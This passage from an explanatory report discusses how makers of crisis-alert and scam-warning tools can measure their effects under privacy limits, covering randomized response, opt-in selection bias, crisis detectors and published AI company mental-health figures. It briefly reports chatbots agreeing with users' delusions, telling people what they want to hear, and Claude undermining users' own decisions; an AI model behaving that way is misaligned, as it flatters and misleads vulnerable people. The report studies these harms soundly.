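The maker of a crisis tool will want to check the results as they come in, so that it can stop a harmful message early. But an ordinary 95% confidence interval is only reliable if it is checked once, at a time chosen in advance. If the maker checks every day and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist is much higher than 5%.

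Waudby-Smith and colleagues solve this for experiments in which every phone adds its own noise. They calculate a series of intervals that have, say, a 95% chance of all containing the true value, however long the experiment runs. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but the maker can look at the results at any time and stop the experiment for any reason. Each phone also combines its group and its outcome into one number before randomizing it, so the server can't be sure of either.

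In one simulation, the treatment was harmful at first and helpful later. Its average effect turned positive after 618 people, and the method established this after 1,654. A real maker would face a similar delay before it could be confident that a message was doing harm. *Asymptotic Anytime-Valid Quantile Inference under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) develops the same kind of monitoring for quantiles, such as the median.

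Checking interim results is riskier for privacy if a server monitors the true totals and adds noise only to what it publishes. *DP-SPRT* (2025) treats the time when an experiment stops as part of the result, because it can also reveal information. If the experiment would have run another day without Ana's answer, a well-informed snoop can work out what she answered from the stopping date. The server therefore has to randomize the decision to stop as well. Randomized response avoids this problem because Ana's answer is already noisy when it reaches the server.

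### What runs out first

Each new result about the same people uses up some of the budget, because the values of ε add together. Suppose a maker allows a total of ε = 1 and wants a new count every day for 30 days. If it divides the budget equally, noise will typically change each daily count by 42 people, compared with 1.4 people for a single count at the end.

Randomized response has the same weakness. If Ana's phone answers the same question every day for 30 days, with new coin flips each time at ε = 1, there is a more than 99% chance that most of the answers will be true. Anyone who can link them can then infer her real answer from the majority.

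The number of users limits small tools before the budget does. Suppose again that 2,000 people use The Guardian and that a different 20 of them see a pause each week. Detecting a nine-point difference like Koko's takes about 460 people with a known outcome in each group, by the standard formula for trial size. Viridia would need about 46 weeks to fill both groups, or more than four years with randomized response at ε = 1.

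Weekly totals would again be too small to release. If Viridia instead waited for one total per group at the end, it would go most of a year without knowing whether the pause was upsetting people. Large companies don't have this problem. Google, for example, put 3.5 million devices in each group when it tested a new language model for its Gboard keyboard, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026).

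Even with a large experiment, it can be hard to tell whether an intervention works for small groups of people. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss*, used data from a marketing experiment in which 64,000 customers had received different emails or none. They simulated several privacy restrictions at once, including unmatched purchases, noise and a minimum group size of 100. With a few broad customer categories, the data still supported a benefit from the emails in every one. With very fine categories, the data supported a benefit in only 36.0% of them, and the minimum group size suppressed 39.5%. These figures don't allow for sampling error, so the real position would be worse.

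An overall average could hide the most important finding about a safety tool. A crisis message might help adults but upset teenagers, and the average would still look mildly positive. The maker could choose one or two subgroups in advance and reserve enough of the privacy budget to measure them. Examining other subgroups afterwards would use more of that budget.

### The group that gets no warning

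Meta describes Scam Alert's experiments as comparisons between versions of the model and mentions no group without warnings. Such comparisons can show which version leads more people to block a sender, but not how many people would have blocked the sender without a warning.

To learn that, the maker would have to keep the detector running on some phones without giving warnings, then compare people who got a warning with people who would have got one. The phones that gave no warnings would also have to count what their users did next.

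Scam Alert can almost do this already. Its optional log on the phone records separately whether the model flagged a message and whether the user saw a warning, but the totals Scam Alert sends cover only warnings and the responses to them. Meta would have to add a count of flagged chats where no warning was shown, and a count of how many of those senders the user blocked.

The experiment must also measure an outcome that is possible in both groups. For example, WhatsApp users can block a sender whether or not they see a warning. In a crisis tool, people in the silent group have no helpline link to tap, so counting taps would make the pause look effective even if it changed nothing. The tool could instead ask both groups the next day whether they had contacted anyone for help. But that question might lead people in the silent group to seek help, which would make the pause look less effective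 than it is.

Using a silent group also means withholding help from people the software has just flagged as possibly in danger. If 800 people in the silent group are facing a real scammer, and a warning would have stopped 5% of them from paying, the experiment would cost 40 people their money. But without a silent group, the maker could spend years showing users a warning that doesn't work. For scams, the trade seems reasonable if users agreed to the experiment when they turned the feature on and the maker ends it as soon as the answer is clear.

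Withholding an intervention at random is much harder to justify when someone could die without it. The maker of a crisis tool could instead show everyone a list of services and vary only what accompanies the list, as Koko did. It could also show every clear alert and randomly withhold only some of the doubtful ones, many of which will be false alarms. Nobody knows whether showing doubtful alerts does more good than harm, so withholding some of them is easier to defend. The result would apply only to doubtful cases, though, and people in the clearest danger might respond quite differently.

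## Data that users choose to hand over

A maker can learn from totals that 500 people dismissed a warning, but not what any of them had been reading when it appeared. To see individual cases without collecting them automatically, the maker has to ask users to share them. Opt-in export can provide much more detail, but only about users who agree, and they may not resemble the rest.

### What people share, and when they decide

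Communication Safety, a feature of Apple's phones and computers, checks pictures and videos on a child's device for nudity and blurs what it finds. According to Apple's *Improve Communication Safety & Privacy* (2025), people who opt in contribute to private aggregate statistics, including the share of all images and videos sent and received that the software identified as explicit, and the number of taps on "Ways to get help". Calculating that share requires a count of the pictures the software checked, whereas WhatsApp's Scam Alert doesn't count the chats it checks. The share doesn't show how many flagged pictures were really explicit, or how many explicit ones the software missed. The opt-in switch is in the Screen Time settings, which parents often manage, so a parent may be deciding for the child.

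People can share far more about features such as Crash Detection, which can call for help after a serious car crash. Apple's *Improve Safety Features & Privacy* explains that a participating phone or watch may send raw motion sensor readings, a rough location, the user's gender and approximate age, and whether an alert led to an emergency call. Engineers could run the raw readings from a crash through a new version of the detector, which they couldn't do with totals. Apple says the data contain nothing personally identifiable, but a rough location and time might be enough to identify someone whose crash was in the local news.

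Meta receives message text when a WhatsApp user reports a chat. With Scam Alert, users who mark a flagged chat as trusted can also choose to share the last five messages they received in it. The model flagged these chats and the user thought they were harmless, so this option collects suspected false alarms. It can't collect missed scams, because a missed scam produces no warning for the user to reject. Nobody asks the person who sent the five messages for permission to share them.

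| Tool | What leaves the device | When the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Communication Safety | Counts, for noisy totals | At any time, in the settings |
| Crash Detection and similar features | Possibly raw sensor data, alerts and responses | At any time, in the settings |
| Scam Alert's five-message offer | Five received messages | After rejecting a warning |
| The Guardian | A feedback file | Whenever the user exports it by hand |

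Apple also combined opt-in with private totals to check whether some demographic groups had more trouble adding an identity card to their phones. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* reports that outside experts supported asking people to opt in and deleting the data after 90 days, but said private collection alone was not enough to address algorithmic bias. Privacy techniques also can't correct for differences between people who opt in and people who don't. If people who gave up on adding a card rarely opted in, the feature would look better than it was.

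### How a few hundred exports can mislead

Suppose a tool has 10,000 users and helps 30% of them. Of the 3,000 people it helped, 8% export their feedback, perhaps out of gratitude. Of the other 7,000, only 2% do. The maker receives 240 files from people the tool helped and 140 from people it didn't, and concludes that the tool helps 63% of its users.

The size of this error follows from a short calculation. Let Y be 1 for a person the tool helped and 0 for anyone else, and let R be 1 for a person who shares and 0 for anyone else. The average outcome among sharers is the average of R × Y divided by the average of R, so

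sharers' average − true average = (average of RY − average of R × average of Y) / average of R.

The numerator is the covariance between sharing and outcome. It is positive if people with good outcomes share more often, negative if they share less often, and zero if the two are unrelated. The denominator is the proportion of users who take part. In the example, the covariance is 0.024 − 0.038 × 0.30 = 0.0126. Dividing by 0.038 gives 0.33, the gap between 30% and 63%.

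The formula doesn't include the number of users, so with ten million users the maker would receive 380,000 files and still conclude that the tool helps 63%. Persuading more people to share wouldn't help either if it raised both export rates in the same proportion, since rates of 16% and 4% also give 63%. The estimate is off because people the tool helped are four times as likely to export.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the same error as a product of three terms:

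error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the share of people who take part, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and the outcome. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero, and closer in larger populations, but nothing keeps it there when people choose whether to take part.

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey of voters, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so was about −0.005. Even a correlation that small would have made reports from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

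In the example of the exported files, ρ is 0.14. By Meng's method, the 380 files are about as accurate as a random sample of two users. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from 58% to 68%. With 380,000 files it would narrow to between 63.0% and 63.3%, still far from 30%. Meng warns that, with biased data like these, a larger sample makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

A self-selected sample can be better than a random survey if it covers most of the population. Meng compares a survey of 1% of the population, with a 60% response rate, to a self-reported dataset covering 80% of the population. He prefers the dataset if people are missing from both for similar reasons. Few opt-in programmes are likely to get near 80%. A maker also can't use the exports to calculate ρ, the correlation between whether people share their data and the value being measured, and correct for it, because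 the exports only include people who chose to share.

### How many people say yes

There appear to be no published opt-in rates for Apple's two programmes or WhatsApp's offer. The closest evidence comes from other software that sends usage records only if the user agrees, and from data donation, in which people obtain their own records from a company and give them to researchers.

The team behind the Go programming language planned to collect usage records by default, but switched to opt-in after many users raised concerns. The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* (2024) reports that about 100 people then turned on uploading for one of the team's tools, almost none of them on Windows. When the team had the VS Code editor ask 5% of its Go users to share data, the sample grew to about 1,800 a week. VS Code users were now overrepresented, but many people had evidently been willing to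 share and had never looked for the setting.

People who are willing to share their data often don't when sharing takes effort. Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*, asked 2,086 Dutch people aged 50 and over for the activity records on their phones, offering €5 in return. Of the whole sample, 29% were willing, 17% started and 12% succeeded. The instructions had 9 to 17 steps, depending on the phone. A tool like The Guardian, whose users must export a file and then send it, will probably lose willing people in the same way.

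Half of the people in that study saw an example of the data before deciding, which lowered their willingness to share it by about five percentage points. A maker should still show users what they would be sharing, even though this may reduce participation.

Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025) say in *Can't get enough data?* that donation rates typically don't exceed 25% when researchers ask at the end of a survey. Wildemann and Ambach (2026) got a much higher rate in a Swiss experiment, described in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, by asking for a single click straight after use. They had 205 people question a chatbot about upcoming ballots, then asked them to donate the conversation to an open-source AI project, and 91.7% agreed.

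That figure is probably too high for a safety tool. The donation was simulated, about half of the participants came through LinkedIn, universities and personal contacts, and the analysis left out 79 people who didn't finish the survey. If all 79 had refused, the rate would have been 66%. A question about a ballot is also much easier to share than a conversation about self-harm. Detailed privacy controls didn't change how many people agreed, but participants who had them used them to limit what researchers could do with the data.

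### How sharers differ from everyone else

In the Dutch study, donors were healthier and more active than the full sample. Highly educated people were overrepresented by 17 percentage points, and so were people with high trust in government and research institutions. A maker who knew only this study might assume that volunteers are generally better off than other users.

For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 237 (21%) donated their chats. The donors had used the service for longer, disclosed more to it and reported lower well-being than the other respondents. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this with a Heckman model, which estimates who is likely to donate and uses that to correct the results. The correction depends on assumptions about why people donate that the data can't fully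 test.

A Norwegian study, *Characteristics of participants and nonparticipants in a population based diagnostic survey*, similarly found that people who had sought care for common mental health problems were more likely to take part in a survey about mental disorders. The maker of a crisis tool therefore can't assume that its exports come disproportionately from people who are coping well, or from people who aren't.

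People who agree to share their data sometimes differ little from those who don't. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to share their records from a website that pays people to take part in research. The 425 who agreed had used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who didn't (a median of 0.252 conversations a day against 0.259). This is reassuring about the second request but not the first, because the comparison excludes people who never donated their ChatGPT histories. The 767 who did were only 27% of those eligible for the original study.

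Volunteered logs of the same activity can also differ greatly from one collection to another. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people obtained their chat histories under European privacy law and donated them. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. Even the 300 heaviest WildChat users averaged 2.6. A detector that waits for a pattern to persist would have few turns to examine in most WildChat conversations, so a maker who tested it on them could badly misjudge how often it would trigger.

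Relationships found in donated data can hold more widely even when the donors aren't representative on average. *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) describes a conference talk by Ernesto de León, who invited about 4,600 members of a representative Dutch sample to donate records of their online activity. About 500 did. They differed from the full sample in personality, politics and digital skills, but the links between people's characteristics and their online habits were often similar in both groups. However, some links changed direction, and the comparison didn't include the effect of a safety warning.

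### Four ways to reduce the bias

The maker can ask a random sample of users instead of waiting for volunteers. Each phone could generate a random number and, one time in twenty, ask its user whether the tool helped. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 users in the example see the question, and 60% of those the tool helped and 40% of the others answer. The maker gets 230 answers, fewer than the 380 exports, but would estimate from them that the tool helped 39% of users instead of 63%. The remaining error comes from people who saw the question and ignored it, which is also a problem in randomized trials.

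Asking people to share data before the outcome is known prevents another kind of selection. If they decide at installation and the tool then sends its counts automatically, gratitude for its help can't influence the decision. The sample may still be skewed, because trusting people may be more likely both to agree and to follow the tool's advice. Apple lets users turn sharing off at any time, as it should, but those who do so because a warning upset them will disappear from the data.

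Early agreement is also less informed, because people installing a crisis tool don't know what they might write in a crisis. The tool could let people review each record before sending it, but then whether they share it would again depend on the outcome. A reasonable compromise is to ask at installation for permission to send counts, and to ask again each time the tool would send text.

If sharing were compulsory, the selection would happen earlier, when people decide whether to use the service at all. In *Exploring the Views of Young People*, a British survey that included people with a history of self-harm, about 11% strongly agreed that they would be less likely to use NHS mental health services if they knew researchers would get their data. A crisis tool that required sharing might have complete data about its users but reach fewer of the people who need it.

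Weighting gives more influence to data from groups that are underrepresented among the users who share. Suppose half of the 10,000 users are heavy users, and the tool helps them more often than it helps the others.

| | Users | Helped | Exports | Exports from people helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 5,000 | 2,500 (50%) | 250 | 200 (80%) |
| Light users | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 130 | 40 (31%) |

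Heavy users make up half of all users but sent about two thirds of the files. Weighting heavy users and other users equally lowers the estimate from 63% to 55%. The estimate is still too high because, within each group, people the tool helped are four times as likely to export as people it didn't help. Meng adds that weighting introduces its own error, which grows as the weights become more unequal.

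The maker can't use weights unless it knows how many of its users are heavy users, and the maker of a local tool may not know. *Differentially Private Propensity Scores for Bias Correction* (Chen, Hartmann and West, 2022) describes a way to find out. The maker sorts the shared records into clusters of similar users, then sends the sorting model to people who won't share their records but will answer a differentially private question. Each person's phone computes which cluster its owner probably belongs to and reports a randomized answer. The maker then gives more weight to records from clusters in which few people shared.

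This assumes that sharers and non-sharers in the same cluster are alike, which was false in the table. It also leaves out people who won't send even a noisy answer, and Chen, Hartmann and West acknowledge that ignoring them will often cause bias. A maker that only wants to know whether the tool helped would do better to ask the non-sharers directly, with the same protection.

The tool's maker can measure the intervention's effect by randomizing it among people who have already agreed to share their data. Both groups then consist of the same kind of people, so the comparison is fair even if sharers are unusual. The result is the effect on sharers, which may be larger or smaller than the effect on everyone else.

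If users decide whether to export their feedback after an intervention, the intervention can change who exports and make itself look effective when it isn't. Suppose a pause has no effect on how people feel, and 20% of people feel better the next day whether or not they saw it. If 8% of those who feel better export their feedback and 2% of the others do, half of the exports will come from people who feel better, both among those who saw the pause and among those who didn't. But if the pause also reminds people that the feedback file exists, and this raises the export rate to 12% among those who feel better while the others stay at 2%, the share in the group that saw the pause rises to 60%, and the pause appears to help.

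Sending data automatically removes most of this problem, but software can also lose data unevenly. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (2019) describes experiments in Microsoft's Skype and OneNote. In one, a bug stopped the old version of an app from reporting when people gave up on its opening screen. The comparison group's data therefore left out its least engaged users, and the new version seemed to reduce engagement. The group sizes didn't match, the same warning sign as in the Australian trial of search ads. In another experiment, both groups lost records at similar rates, but losing over 10% of the video data hid the true effect.

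### What biased records are still good for

One record is enough to prove that a fault exists, even if the person who sent it is an unusual user. Go's engineers programmed one of their tools to record when it reached a state they believed was almost impossible. This rarely happened in their own tests, but it happened on many volunteers' machines. According to the Go Blog, a good number of the cases were real bugs that might mildly annoy people but that they wouldn't bother to report. The first discovery came when only about 100 people were sharing data.

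A fault that affects one sharer in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 sharers. If it doesn't appear, the maker has evidence that the fault is rarer than that among sharers, but has learned little about people who don't share their data.

Records that users volunteer can also show a developer what kinds of mistakes its detector makes, if someone checks the labels. In the earlier illustration of Scam Alert, 120 of the 260 chats that users marked as trusted were scams. If WhatsApp trained its model to treat every trusted chat as harmless, the model would learn to miss the scams that had fooled people. A person who read the five shared messages could often tell whether a chat was a scam.

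Donated data takes work to check, and much of it may not be usable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examines how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users. It started with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI and kept 145 after removing those that were too short or were role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

Volunteered logs can show that a harm is possible before anyone knows how common it is. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on usable logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Journalists had already investigated some of the cases and confirmed events described in the logs. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, which made sense for studying how delusions develop but means that the sample can't show how many chatbot users have them. A log can show whether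 the chatbot agreed with a delusion, though not whether the person would have become delusional without the chatbot. Even one case of agreement gives the chatbot's maker a reason to change it.

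## What services that keep records have learned

Some services don't need volunteers, because they keep every message and record who wrote it. They have learned a lot about how well their detectors work, but surprisingly little about whether anyone came to less harm.

### A detector whose mistakes came to light

Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online, lets patients message their clinicians. Most messages are routine, but some come from patients in crisis. Swaminathan, López and colleagues built a detector that brings those messages to a crisis team (*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, 2023). It first keeps only messages that contain at least one of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness". A simple statistical model then scores the remaining messages, and a crisis specialist reads the ones it flags.

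In October 2022 the detector processed 102,471 messages from 32,803 patients, with a reported sensitivity of 98% and a precision of 66%. That precision is high given that only about one message in 200 was a crisis. At that base rate, the reported specificity of 97% would give a precision of about 15%. But the 97% seems to cover only messages that got past the word list, which had already discarded nine messages in ten, nearly all of them harmless. Over all messages, the specificity is about 99.7%. The team also counted ambiguous messages such as "I'm so depressed" as crises, which probably raised the precision.

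In an earlier test, the detector had looked almost useless. The test used 481 stored messages, a third of them crises, and the detector wrongly flagged 88% of the harmless ones. Its precision was 35%, barely better than flagging everything. Many of the harmless messages came from patients in the week before a crisis, which made them unusually hard to distinguish from real crises. Ordinary traffic contains far more messages like "Thanks for helping me meet with someone". Although written tests can overstate how well a detector works, this one understated it, and Cerebral could tell only because it had real messages to compare.

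The sensitivity is less certain than the precision. Specialists labelled every flagged message, but they learned of a miss only if another employee noticed the message and passed it on. The published counts also conflict. One table lists 28 crises among the messages the word list discarded, while the review of misses mentions four. If 28 is right, the overall sensitivity was about 93%.

Cerebral could have checked by reading a random sample of discarded messages, but even that would have left a lot of doubt. If its staff had read 3,000 of them and found no crises, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 1,000. That rate would mean about 93 missed crises in the month and a sensitivity of about 83%.

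Swaminathan and colleagues also report that specialists now saw crisis messages within a median of 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day, down from more than nine hours. The two figures measure different things. The nine hours is an average for chat messages from an internal analysis, and a few messages left over a weekend could inflate it. The new figure is a median, and messages that the detector missed may have waited much longer. Still, the gap is so large that the detector almost certainly saved a lot of time. The researchers leave it to future work to find out whether the faster response kept anyone out of hospital.

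A word list and a simple statistical model could easily run on a phone, but Cerebral needed its records to find the detector's mistakes and its staff to make those mistakes tolerable. The company's advisers had judged a missed crisis to be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but a false alarm at Cerebral took a specialist only a moment to read. A local tool shows its false alarms to the user, so its maker can't simply copy that ratio.

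### People who picked up the phone

Spring Health, the company behind the VERA-MH benchmark, provides mental health care through employers and health plans. Its members regularly fill in questionnaires, and a crisis team phones those who report suicidal thoughts. In *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings* (2025), Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues, who all work for Spring Health, followed 6,131 of these people for six months.

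The team reached 49% of them within 24 hours. According to the study's statistical model, 17.0% of the people it reached reported suicidal thoughts again, compared with 22.6% of the others, which is about 25% lower risk (30% lower odds).

The team tried to call everybody, so the study compares people who picked up with people who didn't. Someone who takes a call from a counsellor may already be more ready to accept help. Suppose half of the 6,131 were ready, and 14% of them would report suicidal thoughts again, compared with 26% of the other half. If 72% of the ready people picked up and only 25% of the others did, recurrence would be about 17% among those reached and 23% among the rest, even if the calls had no effect. Readiness would have to matter a great deal to explain the whole difference, but it could easily explain part of it.

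Graupensperger and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, level of risk and how optimistic people were about treatment. People who were more optimistic were more likely to pick up. This suggests that readiness matters, and one rating on a ten-point scale is unlikely to capture all of it.

Spring Health could hardly leave people in immediate danger without a call, but it could randomly choose some lower-risk people for extra attempts to reach them, then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who never answered. It had no data on suicide attempts or deaths. The four US health systems that tested an online skills course did obtain such data. Keeping identified records therefore makes it possible to link users to data on later harm, but services that keep them don't always do so.

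### What AI companies have published

AI companies hold far more conversations than either of these services. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of distress among users. In December 2025 Anthropic published scores for its chatbot Claude's replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Anthropic has also studied how people's mood changes during emotional conversations and what personal guidance people sought from Claude in March and April 2026.

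| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| In a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | What users write |
| An update cut ChatGPT's poor replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% | The model's reply |
| Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and an older model in 56% | The model's reply |
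| Safety summaries and related changes improved ChatGPT's score by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests that spanned several conversations | The model's reply |
| Claude Opus 4.7 told people what they wanted to hear about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 | The model's reply |
| Users' tone typically becomes more positive during emotional conversations with Claude | What users write |

None of these figures measures what users did after the conversation, or whether they came to harm.

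OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, so the first figure, 0.15%, would be about 1.35 million people. But small errors can greatly distort an estimate of something so rare. If the true share were 0.05% and the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of everyone else, OpenAI would also get 0.15%. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers significantly.

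The 65% reduction is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. Poor replies might have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also wrote the definition of a good reply, trained the model to meet it and graded the model against it. Outside clinicians helped with the definition and rated some of the replies, but they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A model can therefore improve by OpenAI's standard without becoming better for users. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, newer chatbots stopped recommending outside help sooner than older ones, and nobody knows whether that is an improvement.

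In a more demanding test, Anthropic had newer models continue real stored conversations from the middle. People had expressed mental health struggles in these conversations, and older models had handled some of them badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. Users had shared the conversations through a feedback button, so a company that collected nothing else could run the same test.

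The finding about users' tone would be the most encouraging if it held up outside the conversation. Anthropic's study started from about 4.5 million conversations but has the usual weakness of before-and-after comparisons. A pleasant conversation may also do harm. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on a later Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations, which found rare cases where Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. Those people at first rated the conversations positively.

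### The banner nobody has counted

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a local tool's pause is a banner on Claude.ai. A separate classifier scans conversations, and when it detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, the banner offers helplines. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the banner may also offer a safety plan made with Koko, and that neither Koko nor the helplines receive any information about the user's conversations or account. This protects users, but it also means nobody can connect a finished safety plan to the conversation that led to it.

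Anthropic seems to have published no figures on how often the banner appears or how many people tap on it. The reason can't be that it is unable to count, because it reported 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026.

In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel complains that no independent source can corroborate what AI companies release. Anthropic has partly addressed this. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR wrote their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each. Claude read the conversations and answered the questions, and the researchers received only descriptions and counts of groups above a minimum size. A privacy team at Imperial College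 London then tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed.

Such a system could report how often people mention having called a helpline. Its questions would have to allow for the answer "nothing notable", because Anthropic warns that Claude will otherwise find a problem in every conversation. The system couldn't follow people who saw a banner into their conversations the next week, because each study draws a fresh random sample. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks before allowing research that tracks users over time.

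### California's count of referrals

California will soon require some companies to publish one of the missing numbers. The law, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, defined as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. That definition may be broad enough to include some general assistants.

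Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. Anthropic has published such a protocol, though it doesn't mention the law. Under the text as signed, operators must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols. The reports can't include identifiers or personal information about users, and the office must post the data online.

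The count will help catch gross failures. If a popular companion app reported almost no referrals, its operator would need to explain why. A sudden fall might reveal a broken detector, although an annual report would reveal it late.

Comparing referral counts between companies will be much harder. Claude's banner doesn't reappear for about two hours after it is shown, so someone who writes in despair for six hours might see it three times. A chatbot that put a helpline number in each of 60 replies could report 60 referrals for the same night. Claude's banner also appears for people writing fiction about suicide and for people worried about a friend. A rising count could mean more users, more distress, or a more sensitive detector.

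The number of referrals also doesn't measure what people did with them. If ChatGPT gave one referral a week to each of the 1.35 million users implied by OpenAI's estimate, it would issue about 70 million a year, even if hardly anyone called. None of the 53 people in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* reported contacting a helpline after using a chatbot in a crisis, even when it kept referring them to one. Yet 20% sought professional care afterwards and 18% talked to a friend or relative. A count of helpline calls would have recorded all of these people as failures, although nobody knows how many would have sought that help anyway.

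The reports would be far more informative if they also included the number of different people who received a referral and the number who tapped on it. Neither total would identify anyone. A company could produce both without keeping conversations, because phones can contribute to such totals privately, as they do for WhatsApp's scam warnings.

### When people know someone is watching

Keeping records can also deter people from using a service, and the records won't show this because people who stay away leave none. The clearest hint comes from Koko's reluctant users, 42.5% of whom feared a police call. They had told an anonymous app about their distress but were wary of a service that might send someone to their home.

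Spring Health warns people at immediate risk that it may send emergency services to their location if it can't reach them. ChatGPT has a milder, optional measure. Adults can nominate a trusted person, whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. Either measure might save a life, but it might also lead someone to write less openly.

It isn't clear that data collection has the same effect. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 33% of respondents said they had turned to a chatbot because they feared being judged by other people, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. They seem to have wanted to avoid a human listener. But two thirds of the respondents had used ChatGPT, evidently undeterred by its maker's ability to analyse conversations.

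Some people accept help from strangers who have been watching them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, used software to analyze public comments beneath a suicide note on Weibo, a Chinese social network. They sent unrequested offers of support to 12,486 people whose comments suggested suicidal thoughts. Of the 1,403 who gave valid answers to a questionnaire, 69% found the approach acceptable. This is limited evidence of acceptance, because the 69% includes people who chose the midpoint of the scale and nearly nine in ten of the people contacted gave no valid answer. Those who felt spied on were probably less likely to fill in the questionnaire.

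Liu and colleagues could also see what users posted after counselling. In the following month, users wrote fewer words about death and more about the future, but this is another before-and-after comparison.

People have grounds for distrusting mental health software in particular. *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching, and found that 24 contained at least one tracker that the privacy policy didn't name. The researchers mostly couldn't see what the trackers sent, so this doesn't prove that anyone's private disclosures leaked. Patient records did leak in Finland, where criminals copied the patient database of the psychotherapy provider Vastaamo, and the records of about 36,000 patients were released in 2020. Many of the patients also faced extortion.

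If monitoring drives people away, it has to improve the tool enough to make up for losing them. Suppose 1,000 people would write openly to a tool that keeps no records, and 700 would do so if it kept them. The second tool would have to help its users 1.43 times as often (1 ÷ 0.7) to help the same number of people. Better data might allow such an improvement, but it is a large one. The 30% loss is invented, and none of the evidence above gives the real figure. That evidence shows what people say they fear or accept, and none of the studies compares the same tool with and without monitoring.

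A service could run that comparison by offering a random half of its users a mode in which it keeps no records, then asking both halves an anonymous question a month later. This would put it in the same position as the maker of a local tool.

Monitoring can also make the records less accurate. Spring Health's main result depends on whether people report suicidal thoughts a second time. Someone who has learned that a certain answer brings a phone call, and perhaps an ambulance, may give a different answer next time. The people the team reached had experienced this most directly, so concealment could explain part of their lower recurrence. Their depression and anxiety scores also fell faster than other people's, which suggests that some of the improvement was real, but the difference was much smaller than for suicidal thoughts.

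If Viridia had The Guardian upload every conversation it scans, specialists could label the alerts and look for misses, as Cerebral's did. Viridia would soon know the tool's precision and have a fair idea of its sensitivity. It could also see who tapped on the link to Samaritans. But it would still have no comparable group of people who hadn't seen the pause, and its records would end when the user closed the laptop.

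## Deaths, infections and other public records

Laboratories report infections and doctors sign death certificates regardless of what software the patient used. If enough people use a tool, and use varies from place to place, researchers can look for its effect in these public records without learning who used it. The method doesn't work for a tool with few users. The evidence from this method is fairly convincing for apps that warned people about COVID-19, and promising but disputed for the US crisis line.

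### Two estimates for one app

The NHS COVID-19 app, launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020, used Bluetooth to record which other users' phones had been nearby. When a user tested positive and agreed, the app alerted the people they had been close to and told them to quarantine. About 16.5 million people, 28% of the population, used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million alerts by the end of the year. The app identified exposed users on their own phones, so the health service needed no list of names. It knew how many users each area had because people entered the first half of their postcode when they installed the app.

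Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, estimated in two ways how many cases the app prevented. One was a model of the chain from an alert to a prevented infection:

1. The app sent 1.7 million alerts.
2. About 6.0% of the people it alerted went on to test positive, so roughly 102,000 alerts reached somebody who was infected.
3. Some of those people quarantined. The model treats quarantine as 61% effective at preventing them from infecting others.
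4. Some had already infected others before the alert came, so the model counts only the infections that were still preventable.
5. Each prevented infection also prevents the later ones it would have caused.

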